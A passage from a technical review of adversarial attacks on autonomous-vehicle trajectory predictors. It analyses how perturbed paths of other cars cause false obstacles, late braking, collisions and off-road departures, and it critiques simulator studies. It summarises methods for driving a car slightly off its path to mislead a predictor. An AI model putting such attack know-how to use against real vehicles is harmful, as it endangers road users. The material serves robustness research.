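The car leaves the road only when the predicted probability passes 0.4. An attack that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.39 makes the forecast much worse but doesn't change the driving, while a further rise to 0.41 sends the car off the road. If the road edge is a hard constraint, the car stays in its lane and brakes hard once the probability passes 0.5. Even without that constraint, if the penalty for hard braking were 30 instead of 50, the planner would brake at any probability above 0.3 and never leave the road. An off-road departure in a simulation is therefore evidence about the planner's weights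 as well as about the predictor.

Some real cost functions switch even more sharply. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner with a moderate penalty on collision probability and a very high extra penalty once the probability exceeds 0.05. Under such a cost function, raising the probability from 0.04 to 0.06 may well matter more than raising it from 0.06 to 0.6.

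### False obstacles

A false obstacle is a forecast that puts another road user in the ego vehicle's way when the real one will stay clear. The ego vehicle then brakes or swerves unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues give an example using the predictor GRIP++ and a scene from Apolloscape, in which another car drives alongside the ego vehicle and continues straight on. Before the attack, the forecast has an average sideways error of 0.18 metres. The attacker then alters the other car's path by at most 0.5 metres, over three seconds, to push the forecast to the left. The average leftward error rises to 1.27 metres, and in the first few predictions the forecast path crosses the ego vehicle's.

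That average is below the 1.85-metre threshold (half a lane width), but errors usually grow along the forecast. If the error grew steadily over the six predicted positions, it would reach about 2.2 metres at the end. Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have only about 2 metres between them, so an average error below the threshold can still put the predicted car in the ego vehicle's path.

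Zhang and colleagues worked out the response from the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Apollo plans the car's speed on a chart of distance along its path against time. *Adaptive Sampling Control in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) explains that a predicted path that meets the car's own becomes a blocked area on this chart, and the planner must find a speed profile that avoids it. In the example, the planner tries to stop the car before the crossing point, which requires a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared. This exceeds both Apollo's configured maximum for normal driving and what most cars can achieve on a dry road. The figure seems to be the deceleration required under the planning logic, not one that a simulated car achieved.

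When Zhang and colleagues retrained the predictor with perturbed and smoothed paths, the leftward error fell by 28%, to 0.91 metres. The forecast still crossed the ego vehicle's path, but the required deceleration halved to 6 metres per second squared, possibly because the crossing point moved further away. At 10 metres per second, for example, a car stops in 4.2 metres if it brakes at 12 metres per second squared and in 8.3 metres if it brakes at 6, so about four metres of extra distance would account for the whole difference.

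Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo's predictor is a recurrent neural network that uses two seconds of past positions recorded ten times per second, whereas the Apolloscape models use six positions at half-second intervals. The altered path again produced a forecast of a lane change that never happened, and the simulated Apollo car braked. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on sparse data or on a planner written for the experiment. But it is a single demonstration, and they report only that the car braked, not how hard, whether a collision followed, or how often the attack succeeded over repeated runs.

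A wrong forecast can also create a false obstacle in the ego vehicle's own lane. In another of their examples, the attacker drives about 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and varies its speed slightly, keeping within 1 metre of its original positions. The forecast positions fall an average of 2.99 metres behind the car's real ones, up from 0.22 metres. One predicted path is half as long as before, and Apollo's planning logic slows the ego vehicle to avoid a car that is not braking.

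Needless braking is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a single half-second cycle before a correct forecast arrives. Its speed falls to 7 metres per second. If it then holds that speed and the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap between them shrinks by 2.25 metres. This would be harmless in most traffic, but three such cycles in a row would slow the ego vehicle to 1 metre per second, and a close follower might not stop in time.

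In an example from Cao and colleagues, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop and another vehicle hits it from behind. Rempe and colleagues saw something similar when they altered other cars' future paths to provoke collisions. A car braked suddenly in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle braked too, and a third car ran into it. They considered collisions from behind unrealistic and excluded them when tuning their planner. The same doubt applies to the collision in Cao and colleagues' example, because log replay prevents the following car from reacting. The forecast does cause the needless stop, but whether a collision follows depends heavily on the simulated traffic.

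### False clearances

In a false clearance, the opposite error, the forecast shows a clear path when another road user is about to enter it, so the ego vehicle brakes too late. A false clearance requires a real conflict at the same moment as the bad forecast, whereas a false obstacle requires only the bad forecast. An attack that only maximises prediction error may therefore cause false clearances less often than false obstacles, but each one may be more dangerous.

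Replanning limits the harm, provided a correct forecast arrives in time. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at $v = 10$ metres per second, another car will block its lane $d = 25$ metres ahead, and the planner runs every $\Delta t = 0.5$ seconds. If the car can brake at $a = 6$ metres per second squared, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{100}{12} \approx 8.3 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. During each cycle in which the forecast hides the conflict, the car travels another 5 metres. The number of misled cycles $n$ that it can survive is therefore the largest whole number that satisfies

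$$n \le \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v\,\Delta t} = \frac{25 - 8.3}{5} \approx 3.3.$$

After three planning cycles with a wrong prediction, the car is 10 metres from the conflict point. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops 1.7 metres short. After a fourth such cycle, it is only 5 metres away and would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared to stop in time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would reach the conflict point at a speed of 6.3 metres per second.

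The margin is sensitive to speed and delay. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 18.75 metres to stop and travels 7.5 metres each cycle, so it cannot stop in time after even one misled cycle. At the original speed, the car travels 2 metres during a braking delay of 0.2 seconds, which is enough to make the third misled cycle unsafe. One correct forecast between wrong ones helps considerably, because half a second of braking reduces the speed to 7 metres per second and the stopping distance to 4.1 metres.

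Zhang and colleagues describe a delay that would be too long for the car in this example to avoid a crash. In their scene, the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, and the normal forecast shows this almost immediately. They alter the other car's path by up to 1 metre to push the forecasts to the right, away from the ego vehicle. The forecasts then show the car continuing straight ahead, and the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle would travel 25 metres in that time. The comparison is rough because a car that changes lanes usually keeps moving forwards, which leaves the ego vehicle more room than a stationary car would. Zhang and colleagues say that the delay may lead to hard braking or a rear-end collision, but they do not report a simulated crash.

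The average rightward error in this scene only doubled, from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, while the error in the fake-braking case rose about fourteenfold. The relative rise in error is a poor measure of danger, because a forecast that misses a real lane change can leave the ego vehicle with no time to react.

The attack by Cao and colleagues targets six consecutive predictions, which span three seconds. In the worked example, that would be more than enough time for a crash if all six predictions missed the conflict. But a single path has to distort all six, so some may still show the conflict in time to avoid a crash.

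### What damps or amplifies the error

A planner can use all the futures that a predictor outputs instead of only the most probable one. In *Imitative Planning using Conditional Normalizing Flow* (2020), the planner weights the costs of uncertain elements by their probabilities to get an expected cost. With $K$ predicted futures $\hat{y}_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,J(\pi,\hat{y}_k).$$

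Suppose the other car has a 45% probability of cutting in and a 55% probability of going straight on, and the planner assigns a collision a cost of 100. If a perturbation swaps the two probabilities, the expected collision cost of keeping the lane rises from 45 to 55 for a planner that weights each future by its probability. For a planner that relies only on the most probable future, the cost rises from 0 to 100. Weighting therefore makes the change smaller, and it would also have made the planner cautious before the attack.

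The weights help less if the attack shifts the predicted futures. If they all move towards the ego vehicle's lane, or away from it, there may be none that matches what actually happens. Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable future from Trajectron++, so their error figures for that model do not show how often a less probable future remained correct.

#### Safety margins

A wider safety margin leads to more needless braking but fewer late stops. Suppose two cars travel side by side, 2 metres apart, and the planner requires a gap of at least 1 metre. A false sideways shift of just over 1 metre in the forecast is then enough to make the ego vehicle react, whereas without the margin the shift would have to exceed 2 metres. But the margin also makes the car slow down for a real conflict when the forecast wrongly shows half a metre of clearance.

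Rempe and colleagues found a related trade-off when they tuned their rule-based planner's settings, which included the collision-probability limit, maximum speed and maximum acceleration. When they added scenes designed to cause crashes to the tuning data, the collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in difficult test scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. With a learned switch between ordinary settings and a separate set for dangerous situations, the rates were 54.3% in difficult scenes and 4.6% in ordinary ones. The difficult scenes contained altered future paths rather than attacked forecasts, so these figures do not measure resistance to prediction attacks. They suggest that one fixed group of settings is a poor compromise, although an automatic switch might give an attacker something new to exploit.

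#### Keeping several futures open

Contingency planners prepare a separate plan for each group of possible futures but require all the plans to begin in the same way, so the ego vehicle can wait for more evidence before committing to one. In the false-clearance example, suppose the shared beginning slows the ego vehicle gently, at 1 metre per second squared, in case the other car does move into its lane. After four cycles of misleading predictions, the ego vehicle has travelled 18 metres instead of 20 and its speed is 8 metres per second. It needs 5.3 metres to stop and has 7, so it can still stop in time.

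Bouzidi and colleagues compared a contingency planner of this type with one that uses only the most probable future. They ran both in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, with log replay and no attack. Across six learned predictors, the single-future planner had collision rates of 10% to 16%, compared with 2% to 8% for the contingency planner. The contingency planner drove less smoothly and about 1 metre per second slower.

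Keeping several futures open does not explain all of this difference. When Bouzidi and colleagues gave both planners the true future paths of the other road users, the planners still collided in 12% and 2% of scenes, or six scenes and one. This left no uncertainty about the other road users to plan for, so other differences between the planners must account for much of the gap. With only 50 scenes, each collision also changes a rate by two percentage points. The results suggest that planner design matters a great deal, but they do not show how well contingency planning would withstand an attack.

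#### Flickering forecasts

Forecasts can also change abruptly from one cycle to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues measure this by taking two successive predictions of where a road user will be at the same future moment and dividing the distance between them by the road user's current speed. AutoBot's forecasts were less stable than MTR's, scoring 5.46 against 2.61, although both predictors had a minADE of 0.60 metres on recorded traffic from their training datasets.

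With the single-future planner, AutoBot's driving score was 0.585 and MTR's was 0.697, on nuPlan's scale from 0 to 1. With the contingency planner, the gap was much smaller, at 0.790 for AutoBot and 0.818 for MTR. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that AutoBot often gives several futures similar probabilities, so the most probable one keeps changing. The planner then has to keep revising its plan, which makes the driving jerky and can stop the optimisation from settling on a good solution. This explanation is plausible, but the predictors also differ in other ways, and none of these runs varied only how often the most probable future changed.

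An attack that distorts only some of a series of forecasts could produce the same effect. In the illustrative example, a predicted collision probability that alternates between 0.38 and 0.42 makes the lowest-cost plan alternate between keeping the lane and leaving the road. Lattice planners are prone to such jumps because they choose between separate paths. *Tunable and Stable Real-Time Trajectory Planning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) traced stability problems in earlier cost-based lattice planners to a lack of continuity. However, these alternations may also protect the car, because a false forecast that lasts one cycle often disappears before the car has moved far.

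#### Limits of the tracking controller

The car may be unable to carry out the plan it receives. nuPlan's tracking controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which balances deviation from the plan against the size of the control inputs, and the simulated car moves according to a bicycle model. Bouzidi and colleagues note that this prevents the ego vehicle from following physically impossible paths. If a false obstacle causes the planner to command braking at 12 metres per second squared, a car with realistic limits brakes less sharply, and a correct forecast in the next cycle may cancel the manoeuvre before it has gone far. After a false clearance, the same limits make a collision harder to avoid. The car in the worked example needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared after four cycles of wrong forecasts but can manage only 6, so even a perfect forecast at that point comes too late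 to prevent the collision.

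## Collisions and off-road departures in the simulator experiments

Cao and colleagues ran two planners on forecasts from an attacked predictor. When the ego vehicle followed a single plan, it collided in 26 of 150 scenes under one planner and left the road in 43 under the other. These counts show that a perturbed forecast can lead to a crash, but they are weaker evidence of how many crashes the perturbations caused, because the results include no runs of the same scenes without the attack.

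### The planner study

Cao and colleagues ran the rule-based planner, which stays in its lane, and the MPC planner, which can also swerve, in scenes from the nuScenes validation set. The other traffic moved as recorded in the logs.

The ego vehicle either followed one six-second plan or replanned every half second while the attacker tried to spoil six consecutive predictions.

| Run | Planner | Outcome | Scenes | Share | 95% interval |
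|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Rule-based | Collision | 26/150 | 17.3% | 12.1–24.2% |
| Single plan | MPC | Collision | 10/150 | 6.7% | 3.7–11.8% |
| Single plan | MPC | Off-road departure | 43/150 | 28.7% | 22.0–36.4% |
| Replanning | Rule-based | Collision | 12/150 | 8.0% | 4.6–13.5% |
| Replanning | MPC | Collision | 7/150 | 4.7% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Replanning | MPC | Off-road departure | 23/150 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

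Cao and colleagues enter a dash for the rule-based planner's off-road departures in both kinds of run, because its design keeps it in its lane. The intervals do not come from their paper but follow from the counts by Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n=150$ and $z=1.96$. They treat the scenes as a random sample of similar traffic, so they cover bad luck in the choice of scenes but not faults in the design.

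In the single-plan runs, the rule-based planner clearly collided more often than the MPC planner, by 10.7 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 18, if the two sets of runs are independent). In the replanning runs, it collided in only five more scenes. Both planners presumably faced the same scenes, so the evidence for a real difference is strongest if the MPC planner collided only in scenes where the rule-based planner also did. Even then, if both planners were equally likely to collide, the five scenes where only one collided would all involve the same planner one time in 16. The replanning counts alone are too small to show which planner collides more.

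Some of the set-up is also unclear. Cao and colleagues do not name the predictor they used with the planners, and the choice could matter because the miss rate under attack ranged from 44.0% to 76.8% across their four models. They must have used the stronger version of their attack, which changes the car's current position and motion, for the replanning runs, because they state that the version with a fixed current state does not work for consecutive predictions.

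### Why the planner that stays on the road collides more

Cao and colleagues attribute the rule-based planner's higher number of collisions to its inability to dodge oncoming cars. Braking makes a head-on impact less violent but does not move the ego vehicle out of the way.

Earlier results for the same planner support their explanation. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe and colleagues searched for traffic that would make the planner crash, and head-on collisions were the most common result. In most of the head-on scenes they used for tuning, the planner collided under every combination of settings they tried.

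The MPC planner had fewer collisions than the rule-based planner but more failures overall when off-road departures are also counted. It can swerve, which lets it avoid collisions but also lets it leave the road. It failed in 43 to 53 of the 150 single-plan runs (29% to 35%), depending on how many of its collisions happened in scenes where it also left the road. The rule-based planner failed in 26 (17%). With replanning, the MPC planner failed in 23 to 30 scenes and the rule-based planner in 12.

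Which planner did better depends on how serious the departures were. Putting a wheel over the edge of the mapped road at low speed is much less serious than a head-on collision, but a real car that left the road at high speed could hit a pedestrian or a wall that the simulation does not contain. Cao and colleagues do not report how far the ego vehicle went off the road or how fast it was moving. Leaving the road can also prevent a collision from being counted, because a car on the roadside no longer meets the traffic in its lane.

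They illustrate two of the collisions: a side-on collision with another vehicle and a rear-end collision after a needless stop.

The rear-end collision is less convincing than the side collision because the replayed car behind could not brake. The side collision may also be unrealistic, since replayed cars cannot give way, but the ego vehicle may well have driven into the other car's path. The published totals do not separate the two types, so a reader cannot exclude the rear-end collisions.

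### What replanning changed

With replanning, the rule-based planner had 54% fewer collisions than with a single plan, and the MPC planner had 47% fewer off-road departures. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The MPC planner collided in 10 scenes with a single plan and 7 with replanning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Replanning means that a correct forecast half a second later can cancel a bad manoeuvre, but it also changes the attack. The attacker has to spoil six predictions with one continuous path, rather than just one prediction as in a single-plan run. The Apolloscape results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes an attack considerably weaker, so some of the improvement may come from better forecasts rather than from the chance to correct a plan.

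Another set of runs would help separate these explanations. If the ego vehicle followed a single plan while the attacker used the path designed for six predictions, the forecast behind that plan would be about as wrong as those in the replanning runs. Any remaining difference in crashes would come mainly from replanning.

Run length also matters. Cao and colleagues give a duration of six seconds for the single plan but none for the replanning runs. If the replanning runs were longer, the ego vehicle would have had more time to crash, including after the attack ended, and replanning would look less helpful than it is.

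### How many crashes would have happened anyway

Even without an attack, AgentFormer's forecast endpoints were off by almost 4 metres on average, and an ego vehicle that follows a six-second plan based on such a forecast may hit something. The single-plan counts are therefore especially hard to interpret without a baseline from unattacked runs.

The closest substitute comes from Rempe and colleagues, who ran the rule-based planner in unaltered nuScenes scenes. With its original settings, it collided in 1.2% of the 496 scenes they later made dangerous. After tuning, it collided in 4.6% of a separate set of test scenes. Even when they chose the best settings for each test scene, the rate was 3.2%. They blame the remaining collisions on log replay and on scenes in which the ego vehicle starts outside the mapped lanes.

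The substitute rates of 1.2% and 4.6% would mean about 2 and 7 collisions in 150 scenes. The rule-based planner had 12 collisions in the replanning runs under attack, so by this rough estimate the attack added 5 to 10. The 95% interval for the attacked rate starts at 4.6%, so if the higher substitute rate is used, the results are just compatible with the attack having no effect.

This comparison is only a guide because Rempe and colleagues used different scenes, had their planner replan five times a second instead of twice, and gave it forecasts based on the lane map rather than a neural network. Their planner also cannot leave its lane, so it offers no similar comparison for the MPC planner's off-road departures.

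A collision rate on its own is a poor measure of an attack's effect, because planners can also collide often without one. The single-future planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested in nuPlan collided in at least 10% of runs without any attack. That exceeds the 4.7% that Cao and colleagues report for their MPC planner under attack, although the nuPlan scenes were harder and the planner was different.

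#### Which 150 scenes?

Cao and colleagues write that they selected a subset of the validation scenes for the planner study, but their counts are out of 150, the number of scenes in the whole validation set. They may have used every scene and described the selection loosely, or they may have taken 150 short clips from fewer scenes, since each 20-second nuScenes scene is long enough to yield several. In the second case, the intervals in the table would be too narrow, because clips from one scene share the same road and often the same cars.

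A third possibility is that they tested fewer than 150 scenes but divided by 150 anyway. If they had tested only 75, for example, the rule-based planner's single-plan collision rate would be 35% instead of 17%.

Selecting scenes in which a crash seems possible is a sensible way to find useful test cases, but it makes collisions look more common than they would be in all traffic. Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 clips and kept fewer than half of them. In each clip they kept, another vehicle had to come within 10 metres of the ego vehicle without being behind it or separated from it by undrivable ground, and the ego vehicle had to move faster than 1 metre per second at some point. If Cao and colleagues selected scenes in a similar way, their rates apply to situations that favour an attacker.

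### Separating the false forecast from the changed motion

Even with a row for runs without the attack, readers could not separate the effect of worse forecasts from the effect of the other car driving differently, because the attack changes both. If a car in the neighbouring lane moves a metre towards the ego vehicle, the gap between them roughly halves, and the ego vehicle might brake, swerve or collide even with a perfect forecast.

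The experiments lack a control run with the same perturbed path and correct forecasts. Log replay makes this run easy to add, because the simulator has every other road user's future positions and can pass them to the planner. Repeating both the original run and this control on the recorded path gives four conditions. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison for 12 collisions under attack.

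| Path of the attacker's car | Collisions with correct forecasts | Collisions with the predictor's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 3 | 6 |
| Perturbed | 5 | 12 |

In this example, three collisions happen even with the recorded path and correct forecasts, perhaps because of log replay. The changed motion adds $5-3=2$, and the predictor's ordinary errors add $6-3=3$. The extra errors caused by the attack add

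$$(12-5)-(6-3)=4.$$

Only four of the 12 collisions would then be due to the attack's effect on the forecasts. With other numbers it could be nearly all of them. Cao and colleagues report only the condition in the bottom right corner. (The subtraction assumes that the effects simply add up, which may not be true in every scene.)

The changed motion probably matters more in replanning runs than in single-plan runs. In a single-plan run, the attacker alters the path before the forecast, so most of the unusual driving is over when the ego vehicle begins to follow its plan. In a replanning run, the altered driving continues for about three seconds while the ego vehicle moves beside it. The replanning runs, which are otherwise more realistic, therefore need the control most.

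Researchers would also have to decide what the attacker's car does after the altered stretch. If it returns at once to its recorded positions, it may jump sideways by up to a metre. If it continues from its new position and speed, it no longer follows the recording, so a forecast that differs from the recording may be right. Cao and colleagues do not say which they chose.

In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) removed most of the added prediction error by requiring the future path to stay close to the original route. They did not run a planner, so it is unknown whether this requirement would also prevent most of the crashes.

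*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* provides some indirect evidence that the forecasts matter. Its MPC planner had 10 collisions under attack with a standard predictor and none with a predictor trained to resist attacks. If the altered driving alone had caused the 10 collisions, a better predictor would probably not have prevented them all. But an attack designed for a different predictor may produce a different path, so this comparison cannot replace the control.

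### When the attacker aims for a crash

The attack by Cao and colleagues maximises prediction error, but a large error does not necessarily put the predicted car in the ego vehicle's way. In the left-turn experiments by Schumann and colleagues, the attack without physical limits caused the largest average error, yet the share of forecasts that collided with the ego vehicle's recorded path fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. The predicted car was so far from its real route that it missed the ego vehicle more often. An attack aimed at the ego vehicle's plan might therefore cause more crashes than Cao and colleagues found.

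Rempe and colleagues use a method called STRIVE to try to cause a crash by changing how the other cars actually drive. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of an eight-second clip of recorded traffic and alters the next six, whereas Cao and colleagues alter the past motion that the predictor uses.

The method depends on a neural network that has learned how traffic normally moves. The network represents each road user's future as a short list of numbers and can turn any such list into a path. STRIVE adjusts the numbers, lets the planner drive through the resulting traffic, and repeats this 200 times. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

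$$\sum_i\sum_t w_i^t\,\lVert y_i^t-y_{\text{ego}}^t\rVert^2, \qquad w_i^t=\frac{e^{-\lVert y_i^t-y_{\text{ego}}^t\rVert}}{\sum_j\sum_s e^{-\lVert y_j^s-y_{\text{ego}}^s\rVert}}.$$

Here $y_i^t$ is the position of road user $i$ at time $t$, and $y_{\text{ego}}^t$ is an estimate of where the planner will take the ego vehicle. The weight $w_i^t$ is largest for the car and the moment closest to a collision, so the search concentrates on the most promising attacker instead of sending every car towards the ego vehicle. Other terms penalise unlikely traffic, but they are looser for the probable attacker because the network was trained on recordings without crashes and would otherwise be unlikely to produce one.

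Rempe and colleagues report the comparison missing from the attack study. In the same 496 scenes, the rule-based planner's collision rate rose from 1.2% to 27.4% (from about 6 scenes to 136) when another driver behaved dangerously. The average impact speed rose from 8.5 to 9.7 metres per second. The planner replanned five times a second throughout, so replanning does not guarantee safety if the other driver is dangerous enough.

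The choice of scenes also affects this rate. If none of the discarded clips could have produced a collision, the rate for all 1,200 clips would be about 11%. That is much closer to the 8.0% in Cao and colleagues' replanning runs, although the two experiments measure different things.

#### Could the ego vehicle have avoided the crash?

Some collisions are unavoidable, for example when several cars box in the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues therefore run a second search after each crash. They keep the other cars on their dangerous paths and look for a path the ego vehicle could have taken to avoid the crash. They found one in 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes, so about 24% of the 496 scenes ended in a crash that was avoidable in principle.

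Removing several of the terms that keep the traffic plausible raised the collision rate to 45.9%, but the share of crashes with an escape path fell to 58.1%. About 27% of scenes then had an avoidable crash, hardly more than before, because no escape path was found for most of the extra collisions.

The check can count a collision as avoidable even when a planner could not have foreseen it, because the search uses information about the future. In one example, the search avoids the crash by keeping the ego vehicle out of the roundabout before there is any sign of danger. A planner without that information might reasonably have entered. The check would still be useful for the prediction attacks. It could show how many of the 12 collisions in the replanning runs the rule-based planner could have avoided, and how many came from replayed cars that no manoeuvre could avoid.

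#### Dangerous driving and misleading driving

In the supplement to their paper, Cao and colleagues criticise STRIVE for producing unrealistic traffic and show an example in which the attacker drives on the wrong side of the road to hit the ego vehicle. This objection matters a great deal if the aim is to learn how much harm a false forecast can do, but less if the aim is to test how a planner handles very bad drivers, since some people do drive on the wrong side of the road.

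A car that crosses into the ego vehicle's lane is dangerous even if the predictor forecasts it correctly. The rule-based planner forecasts other cars along mapped lanes, so it will often miss a U-turn or a swerve into oncoming traffic, and the bad forecast may contribute to the crash. Rempe and colleagues did not repeat the dangerous scenes with correct forecasts, so their results show that the whole system fails when others drive dangerously, but not how much the predictor contributes to the failure.

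The attack by Cao and colleagues bears more directly on misprediction than STRIVE does, because the other car stays near its original path and mostly obeys the rules. STRIVE makes the better experimental comparison because it runs ordinary and altered versions of the same scenes. A stronger study would combine Cao and colleagues' small perturbations with STRIVE's baseline and escape search, and would add runs with correct forecasts.

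### The CARLA demonstration and later work

On their project page, Cao and colleagues also demonstrate collisions in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, which shows that the effect is not confined to their replay of nuScenes. But the page doesn't include the number of attempts, a success rate or any runs without the attack, so the demonstration illustrates the effect without providing another crash rate. It is also unclear from the page whether the surrounding cars could react.

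A limited search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that reports collisions or off-road departures for a modular system in nuPlan or CARLA both with and without perturbed predictions. Such a study may exist, but the crash counts in this section come mainly from the 2022 planner experiments.

Later attack methods address some of the weaknesses in those experiments. *SA-Attack* (2024) first searches without constraints for path shapes that mislead the predictor, then builds a smoother path that accounts for the car's speed and future route, so that the altered path joins the original future without an obvious break. In a simulator, this would avoid the sudden jump that can occur when the attacker's car returns to its recorded positions. The attack's reported results, on nuScenes and Apolloscape, measure its success against predictors. Li and colleagues likewise aim to make the predictor misread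 a manoeuvre, which does not by itself show that the ego vehicle crashes.

*LLM-attacker* (2025) is closer to STRIVE. It looks for paths for several attacking cars at once and ranks them by the product of three probabilities: that the attacker would drive that way, that the ego vehicle would take its expected path, and that the two would then collide. The expected path comes from earlier runs of the driving system under test, so the attackers' paths change as the system learns from the attacks. This is useful for training, but a falling collision rate could come from better predictions, more cautious driving or less effective attackers.

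## How well displacement error tracks driving performance

Most attacks on trajectory predictors aim to raise displacement error, and most papers about them report little else. Those results matter for safety only if higher error makes the ego vehicle drive worse. The best evidence on this comes from tests without attacks, in which several research groups scored predictors on recorded traffic and then used the same predictors to guide a simulated car.

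### Eight predictors in traffic that reacts

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) selected ten predictors, ranging from a formula that extends a car's current velocity to neural networks that use a map. They ran eight of them in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets in which other road users react to the ego vehicle, and left out the other two because they were too slow.

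Each predictor supplied forecasts to two planners in turn. RVO, the simpler planner, looks for a velocity that avoids collisions over a short period and needs one prediction per step. DESPOT allows for uncertainty about how people will move and searches through many possible sequences of events, which takes hundreds of predictions. Both planners set only the car's speed, while a separate controller steers it along its route. The car therefore could not swerve, and these experiments provide no evidence about off-road departures.

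The driving score combines safety, average speed and smoothness, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The safety component counts time steps when the ego vehicle is less than 1 metre from another road user. Tran and colleagues chose this threshold because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. Close passes can therefore lower a predictor's score even when no collision occurs.

They also measured average displacement error (ADE) both on recorded SUMMIT traffic, where the ego vehicle's motion was already fixed, and on the predictions each predictor made while its own car was driving. If lower error went with better driving, the correlation between ADE and driving performance would be close to −1.

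| Error measure | Correlation with driving score, RVO | Correlation with driving score, DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded traffic | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recorded traffic | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE while driving | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| ADE while driving, fully observed road users only | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| ADE while driving, closest fully observed road users only | −0.77 | −0.51 |

ADE on recorded traffic did not predict driving performance with RVO, and with DESPOT higher error went with better driving. Tran and colleagues reject the idea that less accurate predictions actually improve driving, and there are too few predictors to support it. If each correlation coefficient comes from eight averages, it must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the coefficient of −0.77 is.

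They describe the correlation for ADE measured while driving as much stronger. It has the expected sign with both planners, but a coefficient of −0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in driving scores. Even the best measure in the table accounts for about 59% with RVO and 26% with DESPOT. With RVO, minADE on recorded traffic tracked driving scores slightly better than ADE measured while driving, so improving on plain ADE doesn't always require a simulator. But nobody could have known in advance that minADE would work with RVO and fail with DESPOT.

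### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. Each predictor changes how the ego vehicle drives, which changes how other people respond, and so each predictor ends up with different traffic to predict. In simplified form, with $x_t$ for the ego vehicle's state, $z_t$ for everyone else's and $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, z_t, \hat{y}_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g(x_t, z_t).$$

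Here $f$ is the planner and $g$ is the behaviour of the other road users. A forecast at step $t$ changes the ego vehicle's state at $t+1$ and the other road users' states from $t+2$ onward. In a dataset evaluation, $x_{t+1}$ is the next recorded state whatever the forecast was, so neither effect can occur.

Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car in the next lane will cut in, but in the recording that car stays in its lane. Measured against the recording, the forecast is an error. In live traffic, though, the ego vehicle slows down in response to the forecast, and the other driver moves into the gap this opens, so the forecast helps cause the cut-in. With a different predictor, the ego vehicle might not slow down, and the gap would not open.

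The same feedback makes the correlations harder to interpret. If a car brakes erratically, the drivers around it brake or change lanes in response, and their movements become harder to predict. Bad driving could therefore increase prediction error as well as result from it, so a correlation between the two does not show how much a more accurate predictor would improve the driving.

Log replay keeps the first effect but removes the second, because the ego vehicle responds to its forecasts while $z_{t+1}$ comes from the recording. A simulator with reactive traffic includes both effects, but only as accurately as its model of other drivers allows. Tran and colleagues support their choice of SUMMIT by showing that predictors' errors in the simulator closely follow their errors on Argoverse, a dataset of real traffic ($R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.86). This is good evidence that the simulated traffic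 is about as hard to predict as real traffic, but much weaker evidence that simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle as people would.

### Accurate forecasts that arrive too late

SUMMIT can pause while the planner works, so Tran and colleagues could vary the planner's computing time. They ran DESPOT in real time, then gave it about ten and thirty times as long for each step. The table shows five of the eight predictors.

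| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 10 times as long | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer with map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Social KNN (looks up similar past cases) | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

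In real time, the planner has about 33 milliseconds per step. If predictions ran one after another, that would be enough for 33 constant-velocity forecasts but only one from HiVT. With thirty times as long, the planner could get 41 forecasts from the same HiVT model, and HiVT's deficit to constant velocity shrank from 0.137 to 0.008.

Computing time doesn't explain everything, because the constant-acceleration formula still scored highest when every predictor had thirty times as much of it, ahead of both neural networks that use maps. A slow predictor should also harm planners that need only one forecast per cycle much less than it harms DESPOT.

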